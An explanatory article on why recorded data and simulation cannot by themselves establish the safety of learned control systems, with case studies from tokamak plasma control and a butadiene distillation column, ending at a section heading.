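# Testing learned control systems in simulation and in the field

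## Why neither data nor simulation can settle whether a learned controller is safe

A learned control system is software that has learned, from data or by trial and error, to run a physical or technical process such as a cooling plant, a distillation column or a car. Its safety depends on how the real process behaves under its control. Engineers use recorded data and computer simulation to learn as much as they can about that behavior before putting the real process at risk. Both methods help a great deal, but neither can settle whether the system is safe, for reasons that are much the same for a drone as for a chemical plant.

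### Controllers, policies and closed loops

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a process and sets the process's inputs. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature and switches the boiler on or off, following a rule such as "heat below 19 degrees, stop above 21". That rule, which maps what the controller observes to what it does, is its policy. Heat from the boiler changes the temperature the thermostat reads, so each action affects later ones. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. If someone disconnects the thermostat and works the boiler by hand, the loop is open.

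An engineer writes the rule a thermostat follows, but a learned controller gets its rule, called a policy, from a fitting procedure. This is often reinforcement learning, which trains the policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Usually a program or human operator already runs the process, and anyone who proposes replacing this incumbent controller has to show that the replacement will do no harm.

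The owner of a plant needs evidence that this particular policy will stay within limits on this particular plant. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, state this requirement in a form that allows calculation. At every step the process incurs a cost, for instance 1 for each minute in which the pressure in a tank is too high and 0 otherwise. The policy's expected cost, J(π), is the sum of these costs over a run, with later costs given somewhat less weight, averaged over all the runs that the policy π might produce. The policy is safe if J(π) is no greater than a limit ℓ that the owner fixed beforehand.

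A requirement on average performance is fairly lenient, since a policy can meet it and still fail badly on a rare run. Where a single failure could kill people, engineers also limit the rate of dangerous failures, but that limit is very hard to check.

### Four places where simulator and plant differ

A simulator is a computer model of a physical process, which engineers can use to train or test a controller. They call it a digital twin when they keep it matched to one particular installation. Simulators are appealing because a controller can fail in them many times in an afternoon, even by causing a simulated reactor explosion, without hurting anyone.

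The same policy may behave differently on the real reactor. Its sim-to-real gap is J(π) − J_sim(π), where J_sim(π) is its expected cost in the simulator. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) gives a more general definition that allows any performance measure, provided it is applied identically in both environments. The gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes the difference between the two environments from the difference in a policy's performance in them, because a robust policy can do equally well in both even when the simulator is wrong in many details.

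Da and colleagues trace the gap to four sources, which follow the course of a signal around the loop.

A simulator can supply the exact state of the process, while real instruments give readings that are partial, noisy or late. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) mentions a chemical reactor whose temperature seems to spike because of a passing sensor fault, although the reactor itself is behaving normally. A policy trained only on clean readings will treat that spike as a real rise in temperature.

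Simulations can misrepresent how a controller's actions take effect. Simulated motors tend to deliver the commanded force at once, while real ones lag, have dead zones, and run through low-level control software that the manufacturer seldom opens to outsiders. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) encountered a version of this problem with an eight-rotor drone weighing about 10 kg, described in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*. In simulation, they trained a policy to correct the drone's speed in wind, on top of a conventional control layer modelled on the ArduPilot autopilot software. The real drone flew with ArduPilot itself, which also turned the drone to face its next waypoint, but the simulated layer did not do this. In five real flights, the drone strayed about twice as far from its course as in simulation, though not far enough for them to call it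 unsafe.

**How the process responds.** The real plant may respond differently from the simulated one to the same action in the same state. Aljalbout and colleagues describe this problem in robots that handle parts. Most simulators treat the parts as perfectly rigid and model the contact between gripper and part as a few points. Real materials give under pressure, and friction changes with speed, so a grip that held in simulation can slip on the factory floor.

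The reward in the simulator may leave out something the owner cares about. If the reward for a simulated cooling plant counts only electricity, for example, training may produce a policy that switches the compressors on and off all day, causing wear that the owner discovers later. The sources of error also affect one another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that a late or badly executed action changes the outcome and therefore the reward.

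Safety equipment can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Real installations have interlocks, which are independent devices or rules that force a process into a safe state when it crosses a limit. Simulators mostly omit these mechanisms, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, so a policy may first encounter one on the real machine.

How much do small discrepancies matter? In the worst case, enormously, because they compound. Tangri and Calliess use a standard bound on the size of the gap:

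gap ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) × [ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1 − γ)]

Here c_max is the largest cost possible in one step, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly later costs lose weight. ε₀ measures how far the simulator's starting conditions differ from the real ones, and ε_T measures how far its predictions of the next state differ from reality, on average, over the situations that the policy meets in simulation. Both are differences in probability. If each step costs at most 1, γ = 0.99, the starting conditions are identical, and the simulator's next-step probabilities are off by one percentage point, then the total cost of a run lies between 0 and 100, and the bound permits a gap of 99. Real gaps are usually much smaller, but an engineer can infer almost nothing about the cost of a long run from the fact that the simulator is 99% right at each step.

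### What the logs leave out

Engineers with ten years of measurements from a plant might train and test a new policy on those data instead of using a simulator. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) presents it as the natural choice for chemical plants, where trying unfamiliar actions can be expensive or dangerous.

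Operating logs record only what the existing controller did. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had less than a year of data from a plant run by a hard-coded controller. That controller was deterministic, and many of its settings stayed the same throughout. Models fitted to the data scored well on it because so little varied, but they were of little use for predicting the effect of settings the old controller had never chosen. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) points out that offline learning can join fragments of past operation into a better sequence than any operator ever ran. However, offline learning cannot teach a controller an operation that is missing from the record.

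Feedback makes even the situations in the log hard to interpret. In the thermostat example, the boiler runs hard on bitter days, when the room is slightly cooler than usual, and hardly runs on mild days, when the room is slightly warmer. A line fitted to those readings would suggest that heating cools the room. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) lists this as a standard problem in process plants, where models fitted to closed-loop data can have coefficients of the wrong sign. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) shows with a simple example that parameters which open-loop experiments determine uniquely may be impossible to recover once a controller is in the loop. Statistical methods can get around this, but they work best on data in which someone has deliberately disturbed the process, which makes it run worse in the meantime.

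Changing the controller changes the data. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where engineers wanted to use measurements collected under the original controllers to design better ones. The measurements contained little information about how the mill behaved during the faster variations that mattered most for the new design, and once the new controller was running, the signals looked so different that the engineers needed fresh data.

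A simulator built from logs has the same problem. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) used such a simulator to forecast results under a new policy for two groups of products, then compared the forecasts with what really happened. One group had been managed under the new policy and the other under the old baseline policy. The forecasts were more accurate for the first group. Part of this difference is expected, because the second group's real results came from a different policy than the simulated one. Still, it means that a simulator's accuracy is always specific to a policy, and the policy of most interest has not been run yet.

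The plant also changes over time. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), temperature changes, radiation damage and the slow settling of the machinery cause particle accelerators to diverge from a fixed simulator. In ordinary factories, pumps wear and sensors go out of calibration. Even data that described a plant perfectly last year may therefore not describe it now.

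### How training finds a simulator's errors

A simulator built from physics does not depend on what the incumbent happened to try, but it has faults of its own. Some come from simplification. A simulator divides continuous motion into time steps, and no practical model tracks every eddy in a turbulent flow. Others come from poorly known numbers, such as the friction in a joint, which is hard to measure and changes with use. Builders also leave some things out altogether, such as a worn gear or a lost data packet. Höfer, Bekris and colleagues (2021), in *Sim2Real in Robotics and Automation*, expect that some gap between simulation and reality will always remain, however sophisticated simulators become, and conclude that real-world experiments are necessary. They add that a crude simulator can be good enough for some tasks.

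Engineers may not be able to tell which simulators are good enough by measuring how well they predict. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compared a published simulator for a four-legged robot, itself learned from data, with a rival built for the audit. The rival predicted unseen data better for up to 100 steps ahead, but no policy trained in it could walk. The walking tests used a separate physics model rather than a real robot, and that model may partly explain the failures. Still, the paper's recommendation to use prediction error as a first filter and judge a simulator by how policies trained in it perform seems sound.

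Training makes simulator errors more harmful because it favours policies whose simulated performance is better than their real performance. For example, 100 candidate policies might each have a cost of 10 on the real plant, while their simulated costs have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Training keeps the policy with the lowest simulated cost, which will typically be about 7.5, and the whole apparent improvement is error. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the simulation optimisation bias and proves more generally that optimising on a simulator with uncertain parameters will, on average, overestimate how well the result performs on the real system, even if the parameter errors are unbiased.

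A powerful enough search can find solutions that depend on the simulator's errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from researchers who evolve designs in simulation. Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion by a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors at high ones, and evolution produced creatures that moved by rapidly twitching small body parts. When he tried to evolve jumping, the creatures exploited a bug in the code that handled collisions. Nothing depended on these creatures, but a policy for a chemical plant could also owe its good simulated record to errors in the simulator, and they would be much harder to spot than the twitching.

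The phrase "reality gap" comes from work like this. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, reported experiments with the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They built a careful simulation from measurements of the real robot, evolved small neural networks in it to avoid obstacles or seek a light, and loaded them onto the robot. For each task, they did five runs at each of three levels of simulated noise: none, about as much as they had measured, and double that amount.

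One network trained in simulation without noise circled the arena by always turning through exactly ninety degrees. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted out of the pattern and bumped into things on the side where the network was blind. Too much noise in simulation also caused problems. One light-seeking network came to rely on random jolts to move forward, and on the real robot it mostly jittered from side to side. The authors gave scores out of ten for how closely real behaviour matched simulated behaviour, and the obstacle avoiders averaged 6.2 without noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with double noise. The scores are subjective and the runs few, but the two failures are easy to understand and would not surprise anyone in the field today.

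Engineers now deliberately vary much more than noise. Domain randomisation trains a controller across many versions of a simulator with different parameters, in the hope that reality falls within their range. This often narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but, as Tangri and Calliess observe, it does not establish whether a particular policy is safe in a particular plant.

In 2016, the safety researcher David Woods named a more general form of this difficulty Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John C. Doyle. Simulation and rapid prototyping have become so good that a team can demonstrate nearly any capability if it makes the conditions ideal enough. Such a demonstration does not have to show that the system is robust enough for the real world, where conditions are not ideal.

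### How long a field test would have to run

Careful testing of the controller in the field works for common failures, but a simple calculation shows that it is unlikely to work for rare ones.

Suppose that the controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one hour without a failure is about 1 − λ. The chance of getting through n hours is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is very nearly e^(−λn). Now a tester has seen n hours without a failure and wants to know how large λ could still be. By convention the tester rules out any rate at which so clean a record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The boundary lies where

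e^(−λn) = 0.05, so that λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

If a controller runs for n hours without a failure, the upper limit on its hourly failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%.

A target of at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, is ordinary for a serious hazard. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate targets of this order alongside IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. To meet this target, the tester needs 3/10⁻⁷ hours without a failure, which is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

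Running many copies at once shortens the wait. A thousand identical controllers would need three and a half years, so the method might work for a product that sells in large numbers but is close to hopeless for a one-off plant. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates the test time for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A single test unit would take over a million years on average to produce its first failure, and 10,000 units would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten units.

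Butler and Finelli also considered two alternatives. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from an earlier experiment, they found that one small program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second is to test faster than real time, which can help when inputs arrive rarely, such as once a day. But a closed-loop controller needs a process that reacts to it, and only a simulator can react faster than the real process, so the results are again subject to the sim-to-real gap.

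The 3/n rule is, if anything, optimistic, because its assumptions are hard to satisfy. The failure rate must be constant, but plants drift. The system must stay unchanged, and retraining a policy produces a new policy whose count starts from zero. The tester must notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that future inputs must follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, not merely a similar one. They describe assessors who checked software whose developer had taken care to avoid any dependence on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly, a failure that no amount of testing with the signal present would have revealed.

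The problem is manageable in practice because the learned controller is rarely the only safeguard. Suppose that it runs into danger at most once in 10,000 hours, and that an independent interlock fails to catch it at most once in a thousand such occasions. The combined rate is then at most the 10⁻⁷ per hour of the example. Checking the controller's rate takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous event, and checking the interlock's takes 3,000 successful trips, which can be run on a test bench. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the interlock does not tend to fail in the same circumstances as the controller, as it might if a broken sensor fed them both. That independence has to come from the design, and hours of operation alone cannot establish it.

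### The usual ladder of tests

Since no single kind of test is enough, engineers usually put a new controller through several, each involving a little more of the real process than the last. The names and number of steps vary by industry.

| Step | What happens | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data | Engineers compare the policy's choices with records of past operation | Effects of actions that the incumbent never took |
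| Simulation | The policy runs a computer model in closed loop | The sim-to-real gap |
| Hardware in the loop | The real control hardware runs against a simulated process | How the real process responds |
| Shadow mode | The controller receives live data and only records what it would have done | What those actions would have led to |
| Advisory mode | The controller recommends actions and a person decides whether to carry them out | How it behaves without a person to filter its choices |
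| Limited closed loop | The controller acts directly, for short periods or within narrow limits | Conditions outside those limits |
| Full operation | The controller runs the process | Rare failures and later drift |

The biggest step is from shadow mode to advisory mode, when the learned controller's choices begin to shape what it sees next. In shadow mode, it can look better than it is, because the incumbent keeps its bad recommendations, however frequent, from affecting the plant. It can also look worse than it is, because it keeps receiving situations that its own choices would have avoided. From advisory mode onward, the controller is tested while the plant does its real job, so the people who depend on the plant share the risk. The limited stage therefore often includes a simpler, trusted backup controller that takes over when the learned controller is about to leave safe limits.

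Deciding when to move from one step to the next is the least scientific part of the procedure. Tangri and Calliess say that the decision to deploy currently rests either on unquantified judgement or on trials of the policy whose safety is in doubt.

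## Fusion plasmas: a controller trained only in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Physicists build tokamaks hoping to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Coils around the vessel have to keep the plasma off the walls, give it a chosen shape and keep a large electric current flowing through it. These jobs interfere with one another because changing the current in one coil moves the whole plasma and induces voltages in the other coils.

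A tall, narrow plasma holds heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts slightly upwards, the magnetic forces push it further up, and a controller may have only about a millisecond to stop it. If the controller fails, the plasma can hit the wall and collapse, which physicists call a disruption. Small research machines usually survive disruptions, but Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few could irreversibly damage the plasma-facing parts of ITER, the giant tokamak that 35 nations are building together.

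Learning by trial and error on the machine would also take far too long. A single run, or discharge, lasts one to two seconds on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) trained controllers for TCV on 1,000 parallel copies of a simulator, each of which needed about five hours to simulate one second of plasma. One demanding task took 40 hours of training, equivalent to roughly 8,000 one-second discharges. For comparison, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assembled a data set of about 16,000 discharges from over a decade of work on DIII-D, the largest American tokamak. A half-trained policy would also end many of its discharges in a disruption.

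### Training on a model of TCV

Engineers usually control a tokamak's coils by computing their currents in advance and adding several separate feedback controllers, along with software that estimates the plasma's shape in real time. They have to redo much of this work for each new shape. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced this entire system on the TCV tokamak with one neural network. Ten thousand times a second, the network reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of all 19 control coils.

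The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained this policy in a physics simulator named FGE. Its central equation is a balance of forces:

J × B = ∇p

The left side is the magnetic force on the plasma, where J is the density of the electric current and B is the magnetic field. The right side is the outward force from the plasma's pressure p. Circuit equations describe how the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma drive one another. FGE represents the pressure and current inside the plasma with simple curves and does not calculate how heat moves through it. The shape of those curves depends on numbers that no instrument measures directly.

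The team used domain randomisation to account for unknown plasma parameters. At the start of each simulated run, they drew new values for the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure relative to the magnetic field's, and how strongly its current concentrates at the centre. The ranges came from earlier TCV experiments. The values stayed fixed during the run and the policy never received them, so it had to work for every combination.

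The simulation also modeled the equipment between the network and the plasma. Measurements reached the network with a delay and random noise, both matched to recordings from a steady plasma. The simulated power supplies had a delay, a constant error and a further offset that changed from run to run.

For the reward, the team set targets for the plasma's current, position and shape, turned the error on each into a score between 0 and 1, and combined the scores so that improving the worst one paid best. In Tracey and colleagues' version, scores x₁, x₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … combine to

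Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

When α is strongly negative, the low scores dominate. With α = −5 and equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.33, while their plain average is 0.6. A policy therefore gains little by holding the current perfectly while controlling the shape poorly.

Because training can exploit a simulator's errors, the team used a technique they called learned-region avoidance to steer the policy away from conditions where they knew FGE was unreliable. A simulated run stopped as soon as it entered such a region, and the policy received a large negative reward. The same technique enforced operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil. It also helped with a hardware fault that the simulator left out. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil's current reverses and the requested voltage is too low, so the team penalized currents near zero, and the trained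 policy used higher voltages to reverse the current. The technique protects only against errors the designers already know about.

On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma, then handed control to the network at a preset time. Nobody adjusted the network after training. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

| Plasma | Error in plasma current | Error in shape |
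|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence: raise the current, stretch, move and shut down | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Elongated, 1.9 times as tall as wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity, a D shape facing the other way | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places on the wall | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

For the basic sequence, the team had considered errors of 5 kA in current and 2 cm in shape reasonable aims. The policy was less accurate in positioning the two points where magnetic surfaces cross in the snowflake, missing their targets by 3.7 cm. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, as planned. The shape errors come from a reconstruction that typically agrees with camera images to about 1 cm, so the smallest errors are close to the limit of what could be checked.

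These results are impressive for a first attempt, but the controller's reliability is hard to judge from them because the article's main text describes successful discharges without giving the number of attempts. Degrave and colleagues state that their training does not guarantee that the controller will avoid disruptions, and that a machine unable to tolerate them needs an interlock or a simpler fallback controller.

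### Gains in simulation that shrank on the machine

Tracey and colleagues set out to make the method more accurate and faster to train. They cut training time from 40 hours to about 10 by splitting a long discharge into three parts and assigning some copies of the simulator to each, so the controller practised all three from the start of training. To improve accuracy, they used a stricter reward that kept rising until the error was nearly zero. They then tested three controllers on a simple task, holding a plasma still for one second.

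| Controller | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Improved training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Improved software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but slightly increased it on the machine. Each figure for TCV comes from a single discharge, so the difference between the last two could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest instead that the more finely tuned policy may have been less able to handle the plasma's resistance, which was near the edge of the training range that day. The error started low and grew during the discharge, which fits their explanation.

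The snowflake showed the same pattern on a larger scale. The stricter reward reduced the error in the crossing points from 3.46 cm to 0.27 cm in simulation, but only from 3.66 cm to 1.74 cm on TCV. The simulated error was close to the measured one for the old controller but about six times too small for the new one. The new controller also lost the plasma. After it brought the two crossing points close together, as intended, the plasma's boundary began to switch between them. The vertical oscillations grew, and the discharge disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover.

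Tracey and colleagues concluded that further progress in simulation would achieve little until someone narrowed the sim-to-real gap.

### Learning the plasma model from old discharges

Seo and colleagues worked on a problem that physics simulators cannot handle quickly enough. In a tearing instability, magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break and reconnect, heat escapes, and a disruption often follows. The team trained a neural network on past DIII-D discharges to predict two quantities 25 milliseconds ahead: the plasma's normalised pressure, β_N, and the likelihood of tearing, T, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used this network as the simulator in which to train a policy. Its reward was

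R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

High pressure is good for fusion, so the reward rises with pressure until the predicted likelihood of tearing reaches the threshold k. Beyond that point the reward turns negative. The policy chose the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape, and DIII-D's conventional controllers carried out its choices.

With k at 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of the experiment. With k at 0.2, the most cautious setting, it disrupted. The model forecast the instability 300 milliseconds ahead and the policy tried to reduce the beam power, but the power was already at the minimum that operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. Training had not included this minimum, which the cautious policy often reached because it kept trying to reduce the power.

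A second discharge under the policy disrupted after the machine lost control of the plasma current, a failure that Seo and colleagues consider unrelated to the policy. They also report that all but one of the session's earlier discharges had disrupted. That comparison makes the policy look somewhat better than it should, because in some of the earlier discharges tearing began before the policy could take over.

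A learned model is harder to validate than a physics simulator in one respect. The builders of a physics simulator know what they simplified and can keep a policy away from conditions where it matters. A learned model is least reliable where its data are thin, and those conditions are not documented. Seo and colleagues limited the danger by starting each training step from a recorded plasma and predicting only 25 milliseconds ahead, which gave errors little time to build up. They also checked the policy on 1,000 samples from the archive and found that it lowered the predicted likelihood of tearing in 98.6% of the unstable ones. Because those predictions came from the same model that had trained the policy, the check shows only that training worked. The discharges run with the policy were the only test of whether the plasma would respond as predicted.

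One partial remedy is to test policies in a second model, as Sonker and colleagues did for controllers of the plasma's rotation and temperature. For rotation, the simplest of five policies ranked last in the model used for training but second in the other model. The researchers' own design ranked first in both, which is more reassuring than a single score, though two models of the same machine can still share errors.

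### Controllers in 2025 and 2026

Sonker and colleagues also found that the values in DIII-D's archive, which software reconstructs after each discharge, are smoother than the estimates a live controller receives. They trained another network to turn the archived values into realistic live ones. In simulated tests with live-style measurements, a rotation policy trained without this step scored far worse than one trained with it (−1,032 against −405).

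Sonker and colleagues then tested the controller in two discharges on the real machine. The typical error was about 20% of the target for rotation and 52% for electron temperature, mainly because the plasma stayed too hot. The machine's instruments and actuators often drop out for a moment, and training had not covered such dropouts. They present the two discharges as demonstrations and draw no statistical conclusion from them.

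Control of the plasma's position and shape is more advanced. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies in a physics simulator and ran them in the last part of other groups' discharges, so that a failure would not spoil their experiments. The first policies kept the plasma centred, but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall when the heating was stronger than in the reference discharge. The team learned from this test that the simulator's simplified treatment of pressure mattered. They changed it for a second session, and the new policies held the shape to within about 1.5 cm.

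Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a policy control the plasma's height in more than ten discharges in China, described in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. The policy was active only for a short window before the existing controller took over again. In seven of these discharges, they compared the two controllers over neighbouring tenths of a second. Both usually kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target, and the policy used less voltage in all seven.

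Even here, Xing and colleagues had to correct the simulator before it could reproduce known discharges. They multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one discharge and by 2.3 for another. The policy controlled the plasma less well in a discharge where the window continued into the ramp-down, when operators reduce the plasma current. The plasma then behaved differently from the simulated one, drifted from its target and began to oscillate more.

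### SPARC: a machine without a past

DeepMind has since turned to SPARC, a tokamak in Massachusetts that has no operating record. Its owner, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), wants it to produce more energy from fusion than the plasma consumes. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with CFS in October 2025, built around TORAX, an open-source simulator that DeepMind released in 2024. TORAX calculates how heat, current and matter move through the core of the plasma, which FGE leaves out. The partners plan to combine TORAX with reinforcement learning to find good ways of running SPARC, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and CFS intends to use AI to guide the machine's control system.

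The company then expected to finish SPARC in 2026. In late August of that year, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) still described the net-energy demonstration as a future event.

Engineers can use simulation to test a controller before the machine has run. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) used TORAX to simulate an ITER-scale plasma. Their policy adjusts the plasma's current, heating and height to control its stored energy and its safety factor, a measure of how the magnetic field twists around the ring. They trained it with one theory of how heat escapes from the plasma and tested it, without retraining, with two others. They also changed the density and the share of heating power that the plasma absorbs. The typical error rose from 3.2% to 5.3% in one case and 4.3%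 in the other.

This is useful evidence that the policy does not depend on one theory being right. But all three versions use the same equations for the magnetic field and the same idealised actuators, which lack the dynamics of real equipment. The three tests therefore cannot reveal errors in these shared parts.

In another test, they added a constant error to the energy measurement, and the policy brought the measured value back to its target of 270 megajoules. They reasonably take this as a sign that the policy responds to feedback and has not simply memorised settings. But the result is less encouraging than they suggest, because when the instrument read 50 megajoules too low, the plasma's true energy settled at about 318 megajoules. No feedback controller can correct a false reading without some other source of information, and on a new machine the instruments are unproven too.

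### From small machines to large ones

The method seems likely to carry over to other tokamaks. Degrave and colleagues note that all present tokamaks obey the equations used in simulators like FGE, and they see no reason why future ones should differ. Other teams have since used different simulators to train policies for DIII-D and EXL-50U, and the policies worked on those machines without retraining.

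Only the training method carries over, though, and each machine needs its own policy. On DIII-D, a policy even had to match the way operators had wired the coils that day. TCV's controller also depended more on field data than the phrase "trained only in simulation" suggests. The team used old discharges to set the simulation's starting conditions, the ranges for its unknown parameters and its sensor noise, and they knew that the real power supplies could stick. The builders of a new machine have to estimate all this from design documents and other tokamaks. They can widen the ranges to be safe, but the Khepera experiments showed that too much simulated variation can also spoil a policy.

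ITER's plasma will also differ from TCV's. ITER is designed to produce ten times as much fusion power as it receives in external heating, so fusion will supply much of the plasma's heat, a condition TCV cannot create.

The evidence on rare failures is weaker still. If a policy has controlled ten discharges without a disruption, its true disruption rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. JET, a large European tokamak, brought its rate below 4%, according to a survey that Xing and colleagues cite. Showing that a new controller does as well would take about 75 discharges without a disruption. If a machine could tolerate only one disruption in 1,000 discharges, the test would require about 3,000. EXL-50U, where 95 of 251 recent discharges disrupted, can absorb failures while researchers learn from them, and the laboratory bears the consequences.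 On ITER, a few failures during testing could damage the machine.

A fallback controller would ease this burden only if it can stabilize a plasma that the policy is about to lose. In the EXL-50U discharge with the difficult ramp-down, the plasma moved widely after the incumbent controller took over again. The falling current may have caused this, but the example shows that a trusted controller can be given control of a plasma that is already hard to hold.

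Choi and colleagues suggest starting a new machine at operating points well within every actuator's limits, then moving gradually towards those limits and using each set of measurements to check the simulator. SPARC's operators may be able to do this quickly. *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Nvidia and DeepMind are working on a digital twin of SPARC that will learn from every discharge. This should make the twin more accurate, but a policy retrained on it will need a new run of clean discharges.

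## A distillation column: from simulator to operator advice to direct control

The TCV policy went straight from the simulator to the machine because no person could have checked 19 voltages ten thousand times a second. A distillation column, however, changes slowly enough for someone to consider a policy's recommendation and carry it out by hand. Engineers at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, therefore ran their policy in advisory mode for six months between simulation and direct control. The policy recommended valve settings, and operators decided whether to enter them.

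### Two valves that resisted automation

The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when the ENEOS group bought the business, which became ENEOS Materials. One of its units purifies butadiene, the starting material for rubber in tyres, seals and hoses. Heat boils the mixture in a tall column, and the components that boil most easily rise to the top. Butadiene is hard to purify this way because the hydrocarbons mixed with it boil at almost the same temperature. Swings in the column's liquid level can reduce the quality of the product.

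Some of the heat comes from steam, and the rest is cheaper waste heat from other parts of the plant, which is not always available. A rain or snow shower can also disturb the column at any time. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as they could. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the task in a talk in September 2026. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* gives the fullest account. Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system and the learning software, sponsored the coverage.

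The plant had tried to automate these valves with conventional methods and failed. The standard industrial controller, called PID, adjusts an input according to how far a measurement is from its target, how that error has built up and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and sets the targets for the PID loops. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID performs poorly when there are several disturbances at once, and that advanced process control performs poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material. Sakura said his team did not want to replace conventional controllers that worked, and looked for a task that still kept operators busy.

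### What the algorithm does

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Each part of the name refers to a way of learning from fewer trials. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe a closely related algorithm in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*.

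"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits the decision into one choice per valve. Ten valves with ten possible settings each give ten billion combinations, but choosing for each valve separately leaves only a hundred settings to evaluate. A kernel measures how similar two situations are, which lets the algorithm use similar past situations to estimate how good an unfamiliar one is. Dynamic policy programming changes the policy gradually, so that a few misleading trials cannot alter it much.

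Yokogawa's systems typically need about 30 trials to learn stable control, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written for Chemical Processing by Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa. That is far fewer than the roughly 8,000 simulated discharges used to train one TCV policy, but controlling two valves on a slow column is also a much easier problem.

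In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, argue that an algorithm for industry must learn quickly because every trial on a real process carries risk. At Yokkaichi the trials took place in a simulator, so quick learning mostly saved time. Donepudi and colleagues also compare FKDPP to an engineer who never stops learning, but the plant's staff describe a more conventional policy that engineers train in advance and occasionally replace with a new version.

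### From simulator to control room

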